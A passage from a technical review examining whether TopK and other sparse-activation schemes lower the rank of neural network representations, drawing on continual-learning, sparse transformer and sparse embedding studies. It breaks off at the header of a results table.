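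The boosting rule of Ahmad and Scheinkman, which counteracts this, uses a running average d of how often each unit wins, called its duty cycle:

d ← (1 − r) × d + r × w,

where w is 1 if the unit was among the top k for the latest input and 0 if it wasn't, and r sets how quickly old inputs fade. The unit's boost is then

b = exp(β × (k/m − d)),

where m is the number of units in the layer and k/m is the share of inputs on which each unit would fire if all fired equally often. The layer picks its winners by b times the raw value. A unit that wins too often has a boost below 1, and a unit that wins too rarely has a boost above 1.

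Ahmad and Scheinkman used β = 1 or 1.5, which is a strong correction. If one unit has won on every recent input and another on none, the silent unit's boost is e^β times the other's, whatever k and m are. The silent unit then ranks higher if its raw value is more than about 22% of the other's with β = 1.5, or about 37% with β = 1. But the boost is always positive, so it can't make a negative value positive. A unit whose raw value is negative on every input will stay silent as long as at least k other units have positive values.

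The rule comes from *The HTM Spatial Pooler*, a 2017 model of sparse coding in the neocortex that Ahmad developed with Yuwei Cui and Jeff Hawkins. They wanted units to fire equally often so that patterns would use the whole layer. When patterns do, two random sparse vectors rarely share many active units, so a network is unlikely to confuse one pattern with another. On MNIST, Ahmad and Scheinkman's best sparse network was slightly less accurate than the best dense one on clean images (99.09% against 99.31%). Over 11 levels of added noise, the sparse network classified 103,764 of 110,000 images correctly, against 97,040 for the dense network.

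The dominant-unit explanation predicts that boosting raises the rank, but nobody seems to have tested this. Ahmad and Scheinkman boosted all their k-winner networks but measured accuracy rather than rank, and Abbasi and colleagues measured rank without boosting. One could test the prediction by training the same k-winner network with β = 0 and β = 1.5, then comparing the firing frequencies and the centred spectra. This would take little compute, since both teams used MNIST.

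### Why low rank was useful

Abbasi and colleagues studied continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another without access to data from earlier ones. Ordinary training overwrites what the network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They built on Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), which Gobinda Saha, Isha Garg and Kaushik Roy published in 2020.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. After the network finishes a task, GPM records the span S of the vectors x that this task produced. When the next task calls for a weight change ΔW, GPM removes the part of ΔW that acts on S, so that ΔWx = 0 for every x in S. It follows that

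(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx = Wx,

and the layer's output on the old task stays exactly the same. The mean belongs in this calculation, because the weight change has to leave the activations themselves alone, not just their deviations from the average. An uncentred spectrum was therefore the right choice for Abbasi and colleagues.

With GPM, each task leaves less room for later ones. New learning can only use the null space, the directions perpendicular to everything recorded so far, and once none are left the layer can't learn any more. With 512 units and 50 tasks, each task can add only about ten directions on average. Saha, Garg and Roy made room by ignoring directions with little variance, but this makes the protection only approximate, so the network forgets a little with each task. *Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) builds on the same idea, using the directions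 with small singular values because they are nearly perpendicular to the inputs of earlier tasks.

A low-rank S leaves a larger null space for later tasks. Abbasi and colleagues note that a penalty on the activations' covariance could also reduce the rank directly. They preferred k-winners because the penalty would not make the activations sparse, and sparse activations save power. They treated sparsity and low rank as separate goals, and k-winners gave them both in their networks.

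Dominance across tasks would be harmful, since every task would then compete for the same few units. They therefore added what they call heterogeneous dropout. It counts how often each unit has won over all the tasks so far, and during the next task it keeps unit j with probability

exp(−α × nⱼ / n_max),

where nⱼ is the unit's count and n_max is the largest count in the layer. A unit that has never won is always available. With k = 32 they set α = 0.75, so the most frequent winner is available about 47% of the time. With k = 8 they set α = 3, which brings that down to 5%. The rule does between tasks roughly what boosting does between inputs.

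The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over all tasks at the end of training. Permuted-MNIST uses the perceptron with two layers of 512 units (k = 32) and has 50 tasks, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. The other two benchmarks use AlexNet, a convolutional image network, on five tasks from CIFAR-100 and eight from SuperDog-40, a set of dog photographs.

| Method | Permuted-MNIST | CIFAR-100 | SuperDog-40 |
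|---|---|---|---|
| GPM alone | 36.56 | 28.84 | 39.66 |
| GPM with k-winners | 54.96 | 26.57 | 37.91 |
| GPM with heterogeneous dropout | 28.30 | 32.11 | 42.82 |
| GPM with both | 61.09 | 29.77 | 42.58 |

On Permuted-MNIST, k-winners alone add 18 points of accuracy. The dropout alone lowers accuracy, but it adds another 6 points when combined with k-winners. On the two photographic benchmarks, adding k-winners to GPM alone lowers accuracy by about 2 points. Adding them to GPM with dropout lowers it by another 2 points on CIFAR-100 and makes almost no difference on SuperDog-40. K-winners did reduce forgetting on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 18.60 points with them and 22.51 without.

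The pattern fits the null-space explanation, because 50 tasks should exhaust a layer's null space much sooner than five or eight. It is only indirect evidence about rank, though. Abbasi and colleagues measured dimensions only in the MNIST perceptron, and k-winners can reduce forgetting in another way. Training on an input changes only the next-layer weights connected to that input's active units, so tasks that activate different units interfere less with each other, whatever the rank of either task's activations.

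### Span per task and span overall

S is the span of a single task's activations. Abbasi and colleagues wanted S to be small for each task, but they designed their dropout to make different tasks use different units. They tested this on MNIST followed by a permuted copy, and the overlap between the two tasks' firing patterns fell as they raised α. If each of 50 tasks used ten directions of its own, each task's activations would span only ten dimensions, but the tasks together would span 500 of the layer's 512 dimensions.

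A language model trains on text that mixes all topics together, not on separate tasks, so the comparable quantity is the span of its representations over the whole corpus, which the MNIST experiment doesn't measure. One could compare MNIST to a single narrow topic. A low dimension count on MNIST would be compatible with a high count over a whole corpus, because many small subspaces can together fill a large space.

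Bricken and colleagues also used TopK for continual learning, but they regarded idle units as a defect. Their network protects old tasks by activating a small set of units for each new task and leaving the rest alone, rather than by projection. If most units are dead, a new task has to overwrite the ones that earlier tasks used. They therefore start with k equal to the number of units in the layer, so that every unit learns, and lower it in equal steps to its final value, much as Makhzani and Frey did. They also remove the bias terms and scale all weight vectors to the same length, so that no unit can win just because it has a larger bias or a longer weight vector.

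After pretraining on ImageNet, the network learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time. With 10,000 units and k = 10, it reached 71% accuracy over all ten classes, compared with 21% for a ReLU network of the same size. Adding a method that protects important weights raised this to 86%, compared with 93% for a network trained on all the classes together.

Bricken and colleagues also found that the optimiser can kill units. Adam and RMSProp keep a moving average of past gradients and go on updating a unit with it after the unit has stopped firing. These stale updates killed a large fraction of the units even when the team lowered k gradually, so they switched to plain gradient descent without momentum. They didn't measure rank, but a layer's rank can't exceed its number of live units. The rank of a k-winner layer may therefore depend on the optimiser and the schedule for k as much as on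 k itself, and one would want to know both before attributing a low rank to TopK.

### Ten classes and the rank of the gradient

MNIST has only ten classes, and this limits how a network can learn regardless of its activation function. Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Rank Learning by Design*, start with linear networks, which have no activation function at all. For a batch of inputs, the gradient of a layer's weights is the matrix product AᵀΔ. Each row of A is one input's activation vector as it enters the layer, and each row of Δ is that input's error signal, which tells the layer how its outputs should change. In a linear network, the error signal is the error at the output multiplied by the later layers' weight matrices. With ten outputs, all the error signals lie in one space of at most ten dimensions, so the gradient of every layer has rank at most ten. (With the usual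 softmax loss the limit is nine, because the ten output errors always add up to zero.)

Any narrow layer limits the rank of the gradients in neighbouring layers. Baker and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network with 128 units per layer to reproduce its input, and then reduced the middle layer to 16 units. The gradients in the neighbouring layers then had rank at most 16.

Nonlinearities loosen the limit. A ReLU zeroes different entries of the error signal for different inputs, which can push the signals out of the shared ten-dimensional space. In a network with a two-unit bottleneck, Baker and colleagues found that ReLU restored only part of the missing rank. TopK should loosen the limit in the same way. In a network with one output and a single k-winner layer, the error signals reaching that layer are all multiples of one vector. TopK keeps k entries of that vector for each input,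 and if the supports differ enough between inputs, the masked signals span as many directions as the layer has units. If the same k units win for every input, the layer is effectively linear and the limit still applies. The gradient's rank can therefore stay low when the supports vary too little, but sparsity alone doesn't keep it low.

A low-rank gradient also doesn't force the activations to have low rank. The trained weights are the random starting weights, which usually have full rank, plus thousands of updates whose directions can drift. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) show that this drift is limited in two-layer networks with K outputs, small initial weights and a smooth activation function. The changes to the first layer's weights stay close to a fixed subspace of 2K dimensions, which depends only on the starting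 weights and the first gradient. Their proof assumes squared-error loss, a fixed second layer and inputs with equal variance in every direction.

Six deeper networks were also trained on artificial data with 32 input dimensions and four classes. In the three networks with smooth activations, the weights hardly changed along the 24 directions outside the predicted eight-dimensional subspace. They changed noticeably more in the three networks with ReLU-type activations. The theorem doesn't apply to TopK because TopK isn't continuous, but the trend suggests that a TopK network would stay in the subspace less closely.

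The dense network that Abbasi and colleagues trained had the same ten outputs, so the number of classes can't explain the gap they found, but it does make the result harder to generalise. Telling ten digits apart takes about nine directions in the last hidden layer, so a network can leave most of its units idle with little loss in performance. Classifiers trained for long enough often come close to using only that many directions, as each class's activations gather around a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, which is more than the width of most models. Its number of outputs therefore sets no comparable limit, and leaving units idle would probably hurt its performance more.

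### Sparse features without a k-winner rule

The experiments of Wang, Zhang and colleagues on non-negative contrastive learning suggest the opposite of the MNIST result. Their network uses a ReLU instead of a fixed k, but around 90% of its features were zero for any given image, equivalent to a k of about 51 in a layer of 512. The ordinary version had almost no zeros. The sparse features were also less correlated with one another in a random sample of 20.

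Some of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' other results seem closer to Abbasi and colleagues' account. In one case, 86 of the 512 features never fired on any image, which limits the rank to 426. So features can die with ReLU alone, without any competition for k places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues left dead features out of their plots, so the low correlations apply only to the surviving features. They revived dead features by using the gradient of GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, in the backward pass and ReLU in the forward pass. This made the features more diverse on the two CIFAR datasets but worked less well than plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes.

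The surviving features also varied widely in usefulness. On ImageNet-100, a simple classifier trained on the 512 features with the highest average activation was as accurate as one trained on all 2,048, at 68.9%. With 512 features chosen at random, accuracy fell to 64.3%. For the dense features from ordinary contrastive learning, the choice hardly mattered. Accuracy was 66.5% with the top 512, 66.2% with a random 512, and 66.8% with all 2,048. So the sparse network had concentrated the information useful for classification in a quarter of its features, while the dense network had spread it evenly.

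Features can have low correlations and still be used unequally, because the correlation measure scales all features to the same size. A feature that fires on three images counts as much as one that fires on thousands. The participation ratio doesn't rescale features, so it can be low even when they are uncorrelated if a few of them carry most of the variance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report an effective rank or a participation ratio for these networks. Their evidence counts against the idea that sparse training always makes features redundant, but it doesn't establish that the sparse features occupy more dimensions. The contrastive objective may also partly explain the low correlations, since it explicitly pushes unrelated images apart and an ordinary classification loss doesn't.

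*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports participation ratios for small reinforcement-learning networks without a k-winner rule. After training, one hidden layer had 64 active units (those with an average activation above 0.01) in both expert agents and agents that had got stuck, but the participation ratio was about 11 in the experts and about 31 in the stuck agents. The paper reports errors of up to 5 in its estimates from smaller samples, much less than this difference. The lower ratio in expert agents suggests that learning a narrow task well can by itself concentrate a network's activity in a few directions.

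## Transformers trained with sparse activations

Language models are a harder test of claim (c) than MNIST classifiers. Several teams have trained transformers with TopK or a similar constraint, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of such a model's effective rank with that of a dense model trained the same way. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from how much quality the sparse models lose and how evenly they use their units.

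### TopK on the hidden state

Takahashi and colleagues' models are the most useful here because they apply TopK to the hidden state itself. The team trained Llama-style models with 8, 16 and 24 layers, and a dense counterpart of each, on about 20 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They left the last two layers of the TopK models dense, so a 24-layer TopK model has 22 sparse layers.

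Sparsity phases in over the first 4,000 of the 20,000 training steps. During this period, a unit outside the top 64 still passes on a fraction α of its value, and α falls linearly from 1 to 0. These units therefore keep learning for a while, as such units did in Makhzani and Frey's autoencoders. This should leave fewer dead units, although Takahashi and colleagues don't report how many died.

The main evaluation metric was perplexity on held-out text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

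| Width | Layers | Dense | TopK (k = 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 |

The TopK models are worse at every size, and the gap grows with depth. At width 1,024, going from 8 to 24 layers lowers the dense model's perplexity by 2.91 and the TopK model's by only 1.17. A likely reason is that each sparse layer has to fit everything it passes on into 64 values, so new information displaces old. That would limit how much the vector for one token can hold, regardless of which units other tokens use.

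Takahashi and colleagues' largest model, with 24 layers and width 2,048, was much less accurate with TopK on two benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the dense model scored 64.06% and the matching TopK model 32.62%. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage and also has four options, accuracy fell from 37.49% to 27.90%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that TopK does not materially degrade performance, and its description of the accuracy differences for this model as just a few points.

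The TopK models' higher perplexity doesn't explain their drop on ARC-Easy. The dense 24-layer model with width 1,024 has almost the same perplexity as the largest TopK model (11.76 against 11.63), yet it scored 56.27%. The TopK models may perform worse on text unlike their training data. In the largest pair, the TopK model's perplexity was about a quarter higher than the dense model's on held-out text from the training corpus, but on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, it was 21.98 against 11.73.

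### What the perplexities suggest about rank

Takahashi and colleagues don't report the rank of any activations, but they did vary k in the 8-layer model with width 1,024:

| k | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 |
| 16 | 17.32 |
| 32 | 16.55 |
| 64 | 16.13 |
| 128 | 15.91 |
| 256 | 15.89 |
| 512 | 15.81 |
| Dense | 14.67 |

If TopK selected the same eight units for every token in the k = 8 model, the sparse layers would amount to a transformer with a hidden state of eight numbers. Those numbers would have to give the two dense layers all their information about the token and its context, and such a model would almost certainly do far worse than 18.75. If the selected units can vary from token to token, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 units out of 1,024, so the choice itself can carry a lot of information.

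The effect of width is better evidence. Takahashi and colleagues also kept k at 64 in the 8-layer model and made the hidden state wider:

| Width | TopK (k = 64) | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16.13 | 14.67 |
| 2,048 | 12.32 | 11.22 |
| 3,072 | 10.91 | – |
| 4,096 | 10.16 | – |
| 8,192 | 10.28 | – |

Doubling the width lowered the loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) by about 0.27 for both the TopK and the dense model, while raising k from 64 to 512 lowered it by only 0.02. If the hidden states stayed in 64 shared directions, most of the extra units would go unused, so the TopK model should gain much less from the added width than the dense model. A wider model also has more attention heads and weights, so the extra directions may not account for the whole gain, but additional heads that all take input from the same 64 directions would probably not help this much.

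Most of the increase in loss from TopK also seems to depend little on how many units are kept. About four fifths of the difference in loss between the dense model and the k = 64 model remains at k = 512, when half of the units can be active. Takahashi and colleagues apply a nonlinearity to the entries that TopK keeps, and give ReLU as an example. This may explain the remaining difference, because a ReLU would keep negative numbers out of the hidden state whatever k is.

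The two dense layers at the end matter more than one might expect. With k = 64, perplexity was 16.13 with two dense layers, 17.06 with one and 19.40 with none. So a model that keeps 64 units all the way to the output does worse than a model that keeps 8 and has two dense layers to finish. Anyone measuring the rank of these models should therefore look at the sparse layers, because the last two are ordinary dense layers. (The accuracies in these ablations are less reliable than the perplexities. The k = 8 and k = 64 models have identical scores on all six benchmarks, as do the k = 128 model and the dense model, which is almost certainly a copying error.)

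Together, the perplexities make a rank near k very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about the participation ratio. In the worked example, where 32 units fire on every input and the other 32 active units rotate among the rest, the rank is 1,024 and the participation ratio is 124. A language model could have a similar spectrum and still make good use of the directions with small eigenvalues.

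### How selective the units are

Takahashi and colleagues also measured how selectively each unit responds, using what they call token entropy. They average a unit's activation for each token in the vocabulary, scale the averages to sum to 1, and compute the entropy of the result. The entropy is 0 for a unit that responds to a single token and log 32,000, or about 10.4, for a unit that responds equally to all 32,000 tokens.

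In the 24-layer models, units in the sparse layers had an average entropy of 6 to 7 nats, equivalent to an even spread over 400 to 1,100 tokens. Units in the early layers of the dense model averaged 9.3 to 9.5 nats, or 11,000 to 13,000 tokens. A second measure, based on how similar in meaning a unit's top tokens are, was also lower for the TopK models (3.0 to 3.7, against 4.3 to 4.4).

The typical unit therefore doesn't fire on every token, which counts against an extreme version of the dominant-unit explanation from small networks. But a few units could still do so without changing the average entropy much. If 32 of the 1,024 units fired equally on every token, they would raise the average by only about 0.1, although that many dominant units can make the participation ratio much lower than the rank.

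Another problem is that the printed formula divides by the number of tokens in the whole corpus rather than the number of times the given token occurs, which would give frequent tokens more weight. If token frequencies followed Zipf's law, by which the n-th most common token is n times rarer than the most common one, a unit that fired equally on every token would score about 7.3, close to the TopK average. The dense model's scores above 9 suggest that Takahashi and colleagues actually divided by the token's number of occurrences.

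Even when calculated correctly, entropy describes one unit at a time, whereas rank depends on how units vary together. If 64 units all respond to the same few hundred tokens, with activations in fixed proportions, each has a low entropy, but together they add only one direction. Low entropies therefore show that the units are specialised, but the rank could still be high or low.

The steering experiments are slightly more direct, because they test whether separate units have separate effects. Adding a constant to a single unit at every position changed how the model continued the prompt "Once upon a time". Steering one unit produced text about work, another a string of number words, and others text about history and science. By the end of training, the "work" unit responded to that word in nearly all layers, so the layers seem to share axes. But these are a few hand-picked units out of 2,048,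 and four separate directions would fit easily into a 64-dimensional subspace.

### Top-k queries and keys

*Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how evenly a transformer spreads its TopK winners across dimensions. In each attention head, every token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. Xie and colleagues keep only the k entries of each query and key that are largest in absolute value. The value vectors, which carry the content that attention moves between tokens, stay dense.

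Models trained this way lose some quality. Keeping 8 of 64 entries raised the perplexity of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from 17.29 to about 18.2. In Qwen3-0.6B, keeping 16 of 128 entries raised it from 4.66 to 4.81.

Xie and colleagues then counted how often TopK selects each of the 128 positions in the Qwen model, using 200 samples of scientific papers, code, legal texts and medical abstracts. They report the entropy of these counts as a share of its maximum, so a head that used all positions equally would score 1. The average score was 0.94 for queries and 0.93 for keys. A score of 0.94 corresponds to about 96 equally used positions, which is six times the 16 that each vector keeps. The lowest score for any head was 0.85, or about 62 positions.

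They got this result without boosting or any other term that rewards balance. Abbasi and colleagues described the opposite on MNIST, where a few units dominated. The result suggests that a few units needn't take over when a TopK model has a varied corpus to learn. Xie and colleagues similarly propose that training leads the model to use whichever positions help reduce the loss.

Equal firing rates across positions do not guarantee a high rank, because positions can still fire in fixed groups. Queries and keys also affect only the attention weights, so this result covers a small part of the model. Still, these firing statistics come from a transformer trained on ordinary text, so they are more relevant to the question than any result from MNIST.

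### Sparse MLPs beside a dense residual stream

Most sparse transformers apply the sparsity constraint to the MLP's hidden layer and leave the residual stream dense. An early example is the Top-k Transformer of *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), which puts a TopK after the MLP's nonlinearity. The paper also found that ordinary transformers start dense and become sparse during training without a constraint. Adding the TopK makes the sparsity controllable throughout training.

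*Spark Transformer* has a more elaborate version, which a Google team trained with the recipe for Google's Gemma-2 models. The MLP splits its input q into the first r entries, q₁, and the remaining entries, q₂, and computes

V · (GELU(TopK(K₁ᵀq₁)) ⊙ K₂ᵀq₂),

where K₁, K₂ and V are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The TopK result determines which entries of the second factor the model needs to compute, and this saves most of the work. The method treats the scores as normally distributed, so it sets the cut-off about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean if 8% of the units are to survive.

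The Google team calls K₁ᵀq₁ a "low-rank predictor" and its scores have rank at most r, because they depend on only r numbers. The team chose this to save computation and got the best quality with r at about half the model's width. The hidden layer can still span far more than r dimensions, because the scores then pass through the TopK and the multiplication by K₂ᵀq₂, and both operations can raise the rank, as TopK did in the circle example. The predictor's low rank is therefore not evidence that TopK models have low-rank representations.

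About 8% of the MLP units are active for each token, and each token attends to at most 256 others. The attention limit applies to tokens rather than dimensions, so it doesn't restrict the directions that attention outputs can take across a corpus. The fully trained model came close to Gemma-2 on standard benchmarks with 2.5 times fewer arithmetic operations.

The near-equal quality is reassuring, but it is a weak test of rank because the residual stream stays dense. The 8% limit is also loose when several tokens are considered together. If the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, as is common, 8% of the hidden units is about 0.32 × d columns of V. The columns used by four tokens with non-overlapping supports would be enough to span the whole residual stream.

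### Dead units without TopK

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, reached much greater sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed k. They add the average absolute value of the MLP's hidden activations, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the training loss. They also use a ReLU in the gate so that activations can be exactly zero. The following figures are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 5,632 hidden units in each MLP and a residual stream of width 2,048:

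| Training method | Active units per token | Dead units | Loss | Mean benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 911 | – | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| Recommended penalty | 29 | Over 30% | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| Same penalty, with dead units revived | 29 | Almost none | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| Ten times their upper safe penalty, phased in late | 108 | Almost none | 2.293 | 45.9% |

Here a unit counts as dead if it never activates during a training step of about a million tokens, so the count also includes some units that activate very rarely.

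If 30% of the units are permanently inactive, about 3,940 remain, so the rank of the hidden layer is at most 3,940, still nearly twice the width of the residual stream. The approximation for random supports, d / (1 + d/m), gives a participation ratio of about 1,500 for the MLP output with all 5,632 units and about 1,350 with 3,940. Losing 30% of the units would lower the ratio by only about a tenth if the remaining units fire about equally often and independently of one another. Uneven firing among the remaining units could have a much larger effect.

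The third row of the table matters most for claim (c). After each training step, Cetin and colleagues find the units whose gate is always negative and try to revive them by moving the weights of those gates 10% of the way towards fresh random values. Almost no units are then dead, but the number of active units per token stays at 29. A layer can therefore be equally sparse with a third of its units dead or with almost none dead. Dead units result from how the model trains, and they can be revived without making the model less sparse.

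The other remedy was to train without a penalty for 5,000 steps and then raise it from zero over the next 5,000. This also prevented dead units but left 108 units active at the end, even with a much larger coefficient. A late start helps because dead units appear very early in training, when the penalty acts on weights that have hardly learned anything. Gradual sparsity may have protected the models of Takahashi and colleagues in the same way.

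Unlike TopK, a penalty also lets the number of active units vary from token to token. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nih" activate few units, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate many. Even with the strongest penalty, when the average was below one active unit per token, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred. A TopK layer would allow the same number of active units for every token, so results on the rank of one kind of model may not apply exactly to the other.

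### Low-rank weights with sparse activations

Some models combine low rank with sparse activations, but only because their designers chose both. *ELAS* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces every weight matrix W in the attention and MLP layers with a product AB, where A has only r columns. In the one-billion-parameter model, r is 512 and the width is 2,048. Each MLP layer's output is then always a combination of the same 512 columns, so it lies in the same subspace of at most 512 dimensions for every input. This is the kind of shared subspace that claim (b) describes, but it comes entirely from the weights and would exist even if the activations were dense.

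Sparsity enters separately. The MLP's nonlinearity is a squared ReLU, and after it the model keeps the two largest of every four consecutive hidden values, a pattern that Nvidia's GPUs can process quickly. Perplexities on held-out text show what each choice costs:

| Parameters | Full-rank weights | Low-rank weights | Low-rank weights and sparse activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.06 | 33.87 | 34.12 |
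| 130 million | 24.36 | 24.78 | 24.80 |
| 350 million | 18.80 | 19.66 | 19.94 |
| 1 billion | 15.56 | 15.53 | 15.69 |

Adding sparsity never worsens results by more than 0.28. The rule, which allows at most two nonzero values in each group of four, changes little once training is under way, because the squared ReLU already sets 84% to 98% of the hidden values to zero. If zeros fell at random, only about 1.4% of groups would exceed the limit at 84% sparsity. Early in training, only about half of the values are zero, and about 31% of groups would exceed it. Li, Yin and colleagues therefore leave the activations dense for the first 1,000 steps. Without this warm-up, the smallest model failed to train.

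They also note that low-rank weights leave the activations themselves at full rank, so they wanted a second method for saving memory. The nonlinearity between the two low-rank MLP matrices can raise the rank, so even a low-rank design doesn't necessarily make the hidden layer low-rank. *R-Sparse* (2025) combines low-rank weights with sparse activations in Llama-2-7B after training, by identifying which input entries and which singular values of the weight matrices contribute most. There, too, the weights' singular values and the sparsity of the activations are separate quantities.

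### Sparsifying a model after training

Applying TopK to an already trained model shows that the directions with the most variance aren't always the ones the model needs, though it doesn't test claim (c). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* keeps only the strongest MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The pruned output leaves more than 100% of the variance in the original MLP output unexplained, so it is a worse estimate than a constant would be.

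With a single d × d matrix trained to correct the pruned output, the model's predictions are closer to the original model's than they are with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP. However, the corrected output leaves considerably more variance unexplained than the transcoders do, so much of the variance in the MLP output evidently has little effect on the predictions. Participation ratio and effective rank still count that variance.

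Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, zeroed the smallest activations in trained models and recorded the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99% of its accuracy. They separately computed the effective rank of the unmodified activations. In gated MLPs, the gate vector and the final hidden vector had similar effective ranks, but the gate vector tolerated less sparsity. They conclude that effective rank may not be enough to predict how well a model tolerates sparse activations.

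### The missing measurement

Xie and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. In the dense Qwen3-0.6B, they counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values of the queries and keys. The count was typically 50 to 60 out of 128 in every layer, slightly lower for keys than for queries. They call this effective rank, although it is a variance-threshold dimension in the terms used here. They cite it as a reason why TopK loses so little, since dense queries and keys mostly use only part of the available dimensions. But they give the count only for the dense model and the firing statistics only for the sparse one, so the dimensions of the two models' queries and keys can't be compared.

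The nearest evidence for claim (c) comes from dropout, a different kind of masking that sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) found that increasing the dropout rate reduced the numerical rank of the trained network's activations in both shallow and deep layers.

It is doubtful whether this carries over to TopK. Dropout can remove any unit, so a network benefits from storing the same information in several units, and units that duplicate one another vary in fewer directions. TopK always selects the same units for the same input, which removes that reason for duplication. Competition for k places might even discourage duplicates, because two units with the same information use up two places. Both arguments are plausible guesses that only measurements on TopK models could confirm or refute.

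The experiment would take little compute compared with training the models. A team could take one of Takahashi and colleagues' 8-layer pairs, run the same 100,000 held-out tokens through the dense model and the TopK model, and compute the centred spectrum of the hidden state after each of the first six layers. With that many tokens, the bias from sample size would be negligible, since a true participation ratio of 500 would measure about 498. The comparison with the dense model is essential because Wang, Ge and colleagues found low-rank structure in the attention outputs of models without TopK.

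Measuring the rank of the TopK model's hidden state both before and after the TopK step would separate two possible causes of low rank. A low rank before the step would mean that training had produced low-dimensional representations, as claim (c) predicts. A high rank before it and a low rank after it would suggest that the step itself lowers the rank, either because it selects the same few units every time or because units fire in fixed groups.

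## Keeping k of many units compared with keeping k fixed dimensions

Claim (b), that TopK confines all inputs to one low-dimensional subspace, can be tested without measuring the rank of a TopK transformer. If TopK projected all inputs onto one k-dimensional subspace, a k-sparse code could do no better than the best k fixed dimensions. Researchers have compared the two kinds of code by accuracy on embeddings and by reconstruction error on language-model activations.

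### Truncated and sparse embeddings

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole input, such as an image or a document, so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. Search systems store millions of them, so shorter vectors save a lot of storage. Matryoshka Representation Learning (MRL), which Kusupati and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network so that the first 8 entries of its embedding work as an embedding on their own, as do the first 16, the first 32, and so on. The training loss has one term for each length, and users can later cut the vector to the length they want. *MIC* (2026) writes this cut as an orthogonal projection onto the first m coordinates. Truncated embeddings are therefore a real example of claim (b), since they all lie in the same m-dimensional subspace.

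Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed sparse codes as an alternative in *Beyond Matryoshka*. Their method, Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), leaves a trained network unchanged and trains a TopK SAE on its embeddings, with four times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions. The latents become the new embedding. The training loss includes the reconstruction error and a contrastive term like the one in non-negative contrastive learning.

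The two methods are compared at the same "active dimension". An active dimension of 8 means keeping the first 8 entries of an embedding or using a sparse code with 8 active latents. The main test uses ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50 network with 2,048-dimensional embeddings. The sparse codes have 8,192 latents, four times as many. Each test image gets the label of the training image with the nearest embedding. Using the full embedding gives 71.19% accuracy.

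| Active dimension | Truncated (MRL, whole network retrained) | SVD, frozen network | Plain TopK SAE, frozen network | CSR, frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.19 | 19.14 | 67.14 | 67.78 |
| 16 | 67.91 | 46.02 | 68.14 | 69.17 |
| 32 | 69.46 | 60.78 | 68.91 | 70.15 |
| 64 | 70.17 | 67.04 | 69.69 | 70.94 |
| 256 | 70.62 | 70.67 | 70.35 | 71.31 |

With 8 active latents, even the plain SAE is 5 points more accurate than the truncated embedding, although MRL had the advantage of retraining the whole network to suit truncation. The gap to the SVD baseline, which also leaves the network frozen, is 48 points. (That baseline comes from a singular value decomposition of the network's classification layer, so it isn't the best possible set of fixed directions for the embeddings themselves.)

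The advantage shrinks quickly as k grows. From k = 32 to k = 256, the truncated embeddings are slightly more accurate than the plain SAE, and only CSR still beats them. Every method is then close to the accuracy of the full embedding, which leaves little room for a difference, so only the low-k rows test claim (b).

Wen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the codes. With 8 active dimensions on the frozen network, the classifier trained on the SAE codes was 73.46% accurate, and the one trained on the first 8 entries of the embedding was 5.15% accurate. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first classifier has 8,192 weights per class, one for each latent, while the second has only 8. The nearest-neighbour test is fairer because it doesn't train a classifier.

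The text results for Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR) are harder to interpret. A CSR code built on NV-Embed-V2, a 4,096-dimensional text embedding model, beat the truncated embeddings of several other models. The gap may not come from sparsity alone, because the underlying models differ and CSR trained on class labels from the same datasets.

### Two active units

The follow-up paper, *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a better test on text. It trains truncated and sparse versions of the 4,096-dimensional embeddings from one model, e5-Mistral-7B. The sparse codes have 16,384 latents. The scores below are averages over 41 datasets covering classification, clustering, retrieval and three other kinds of task. The original model scores 69.99.

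| Active dimension | Truncated (MRL) | CSR | CSRv2 |
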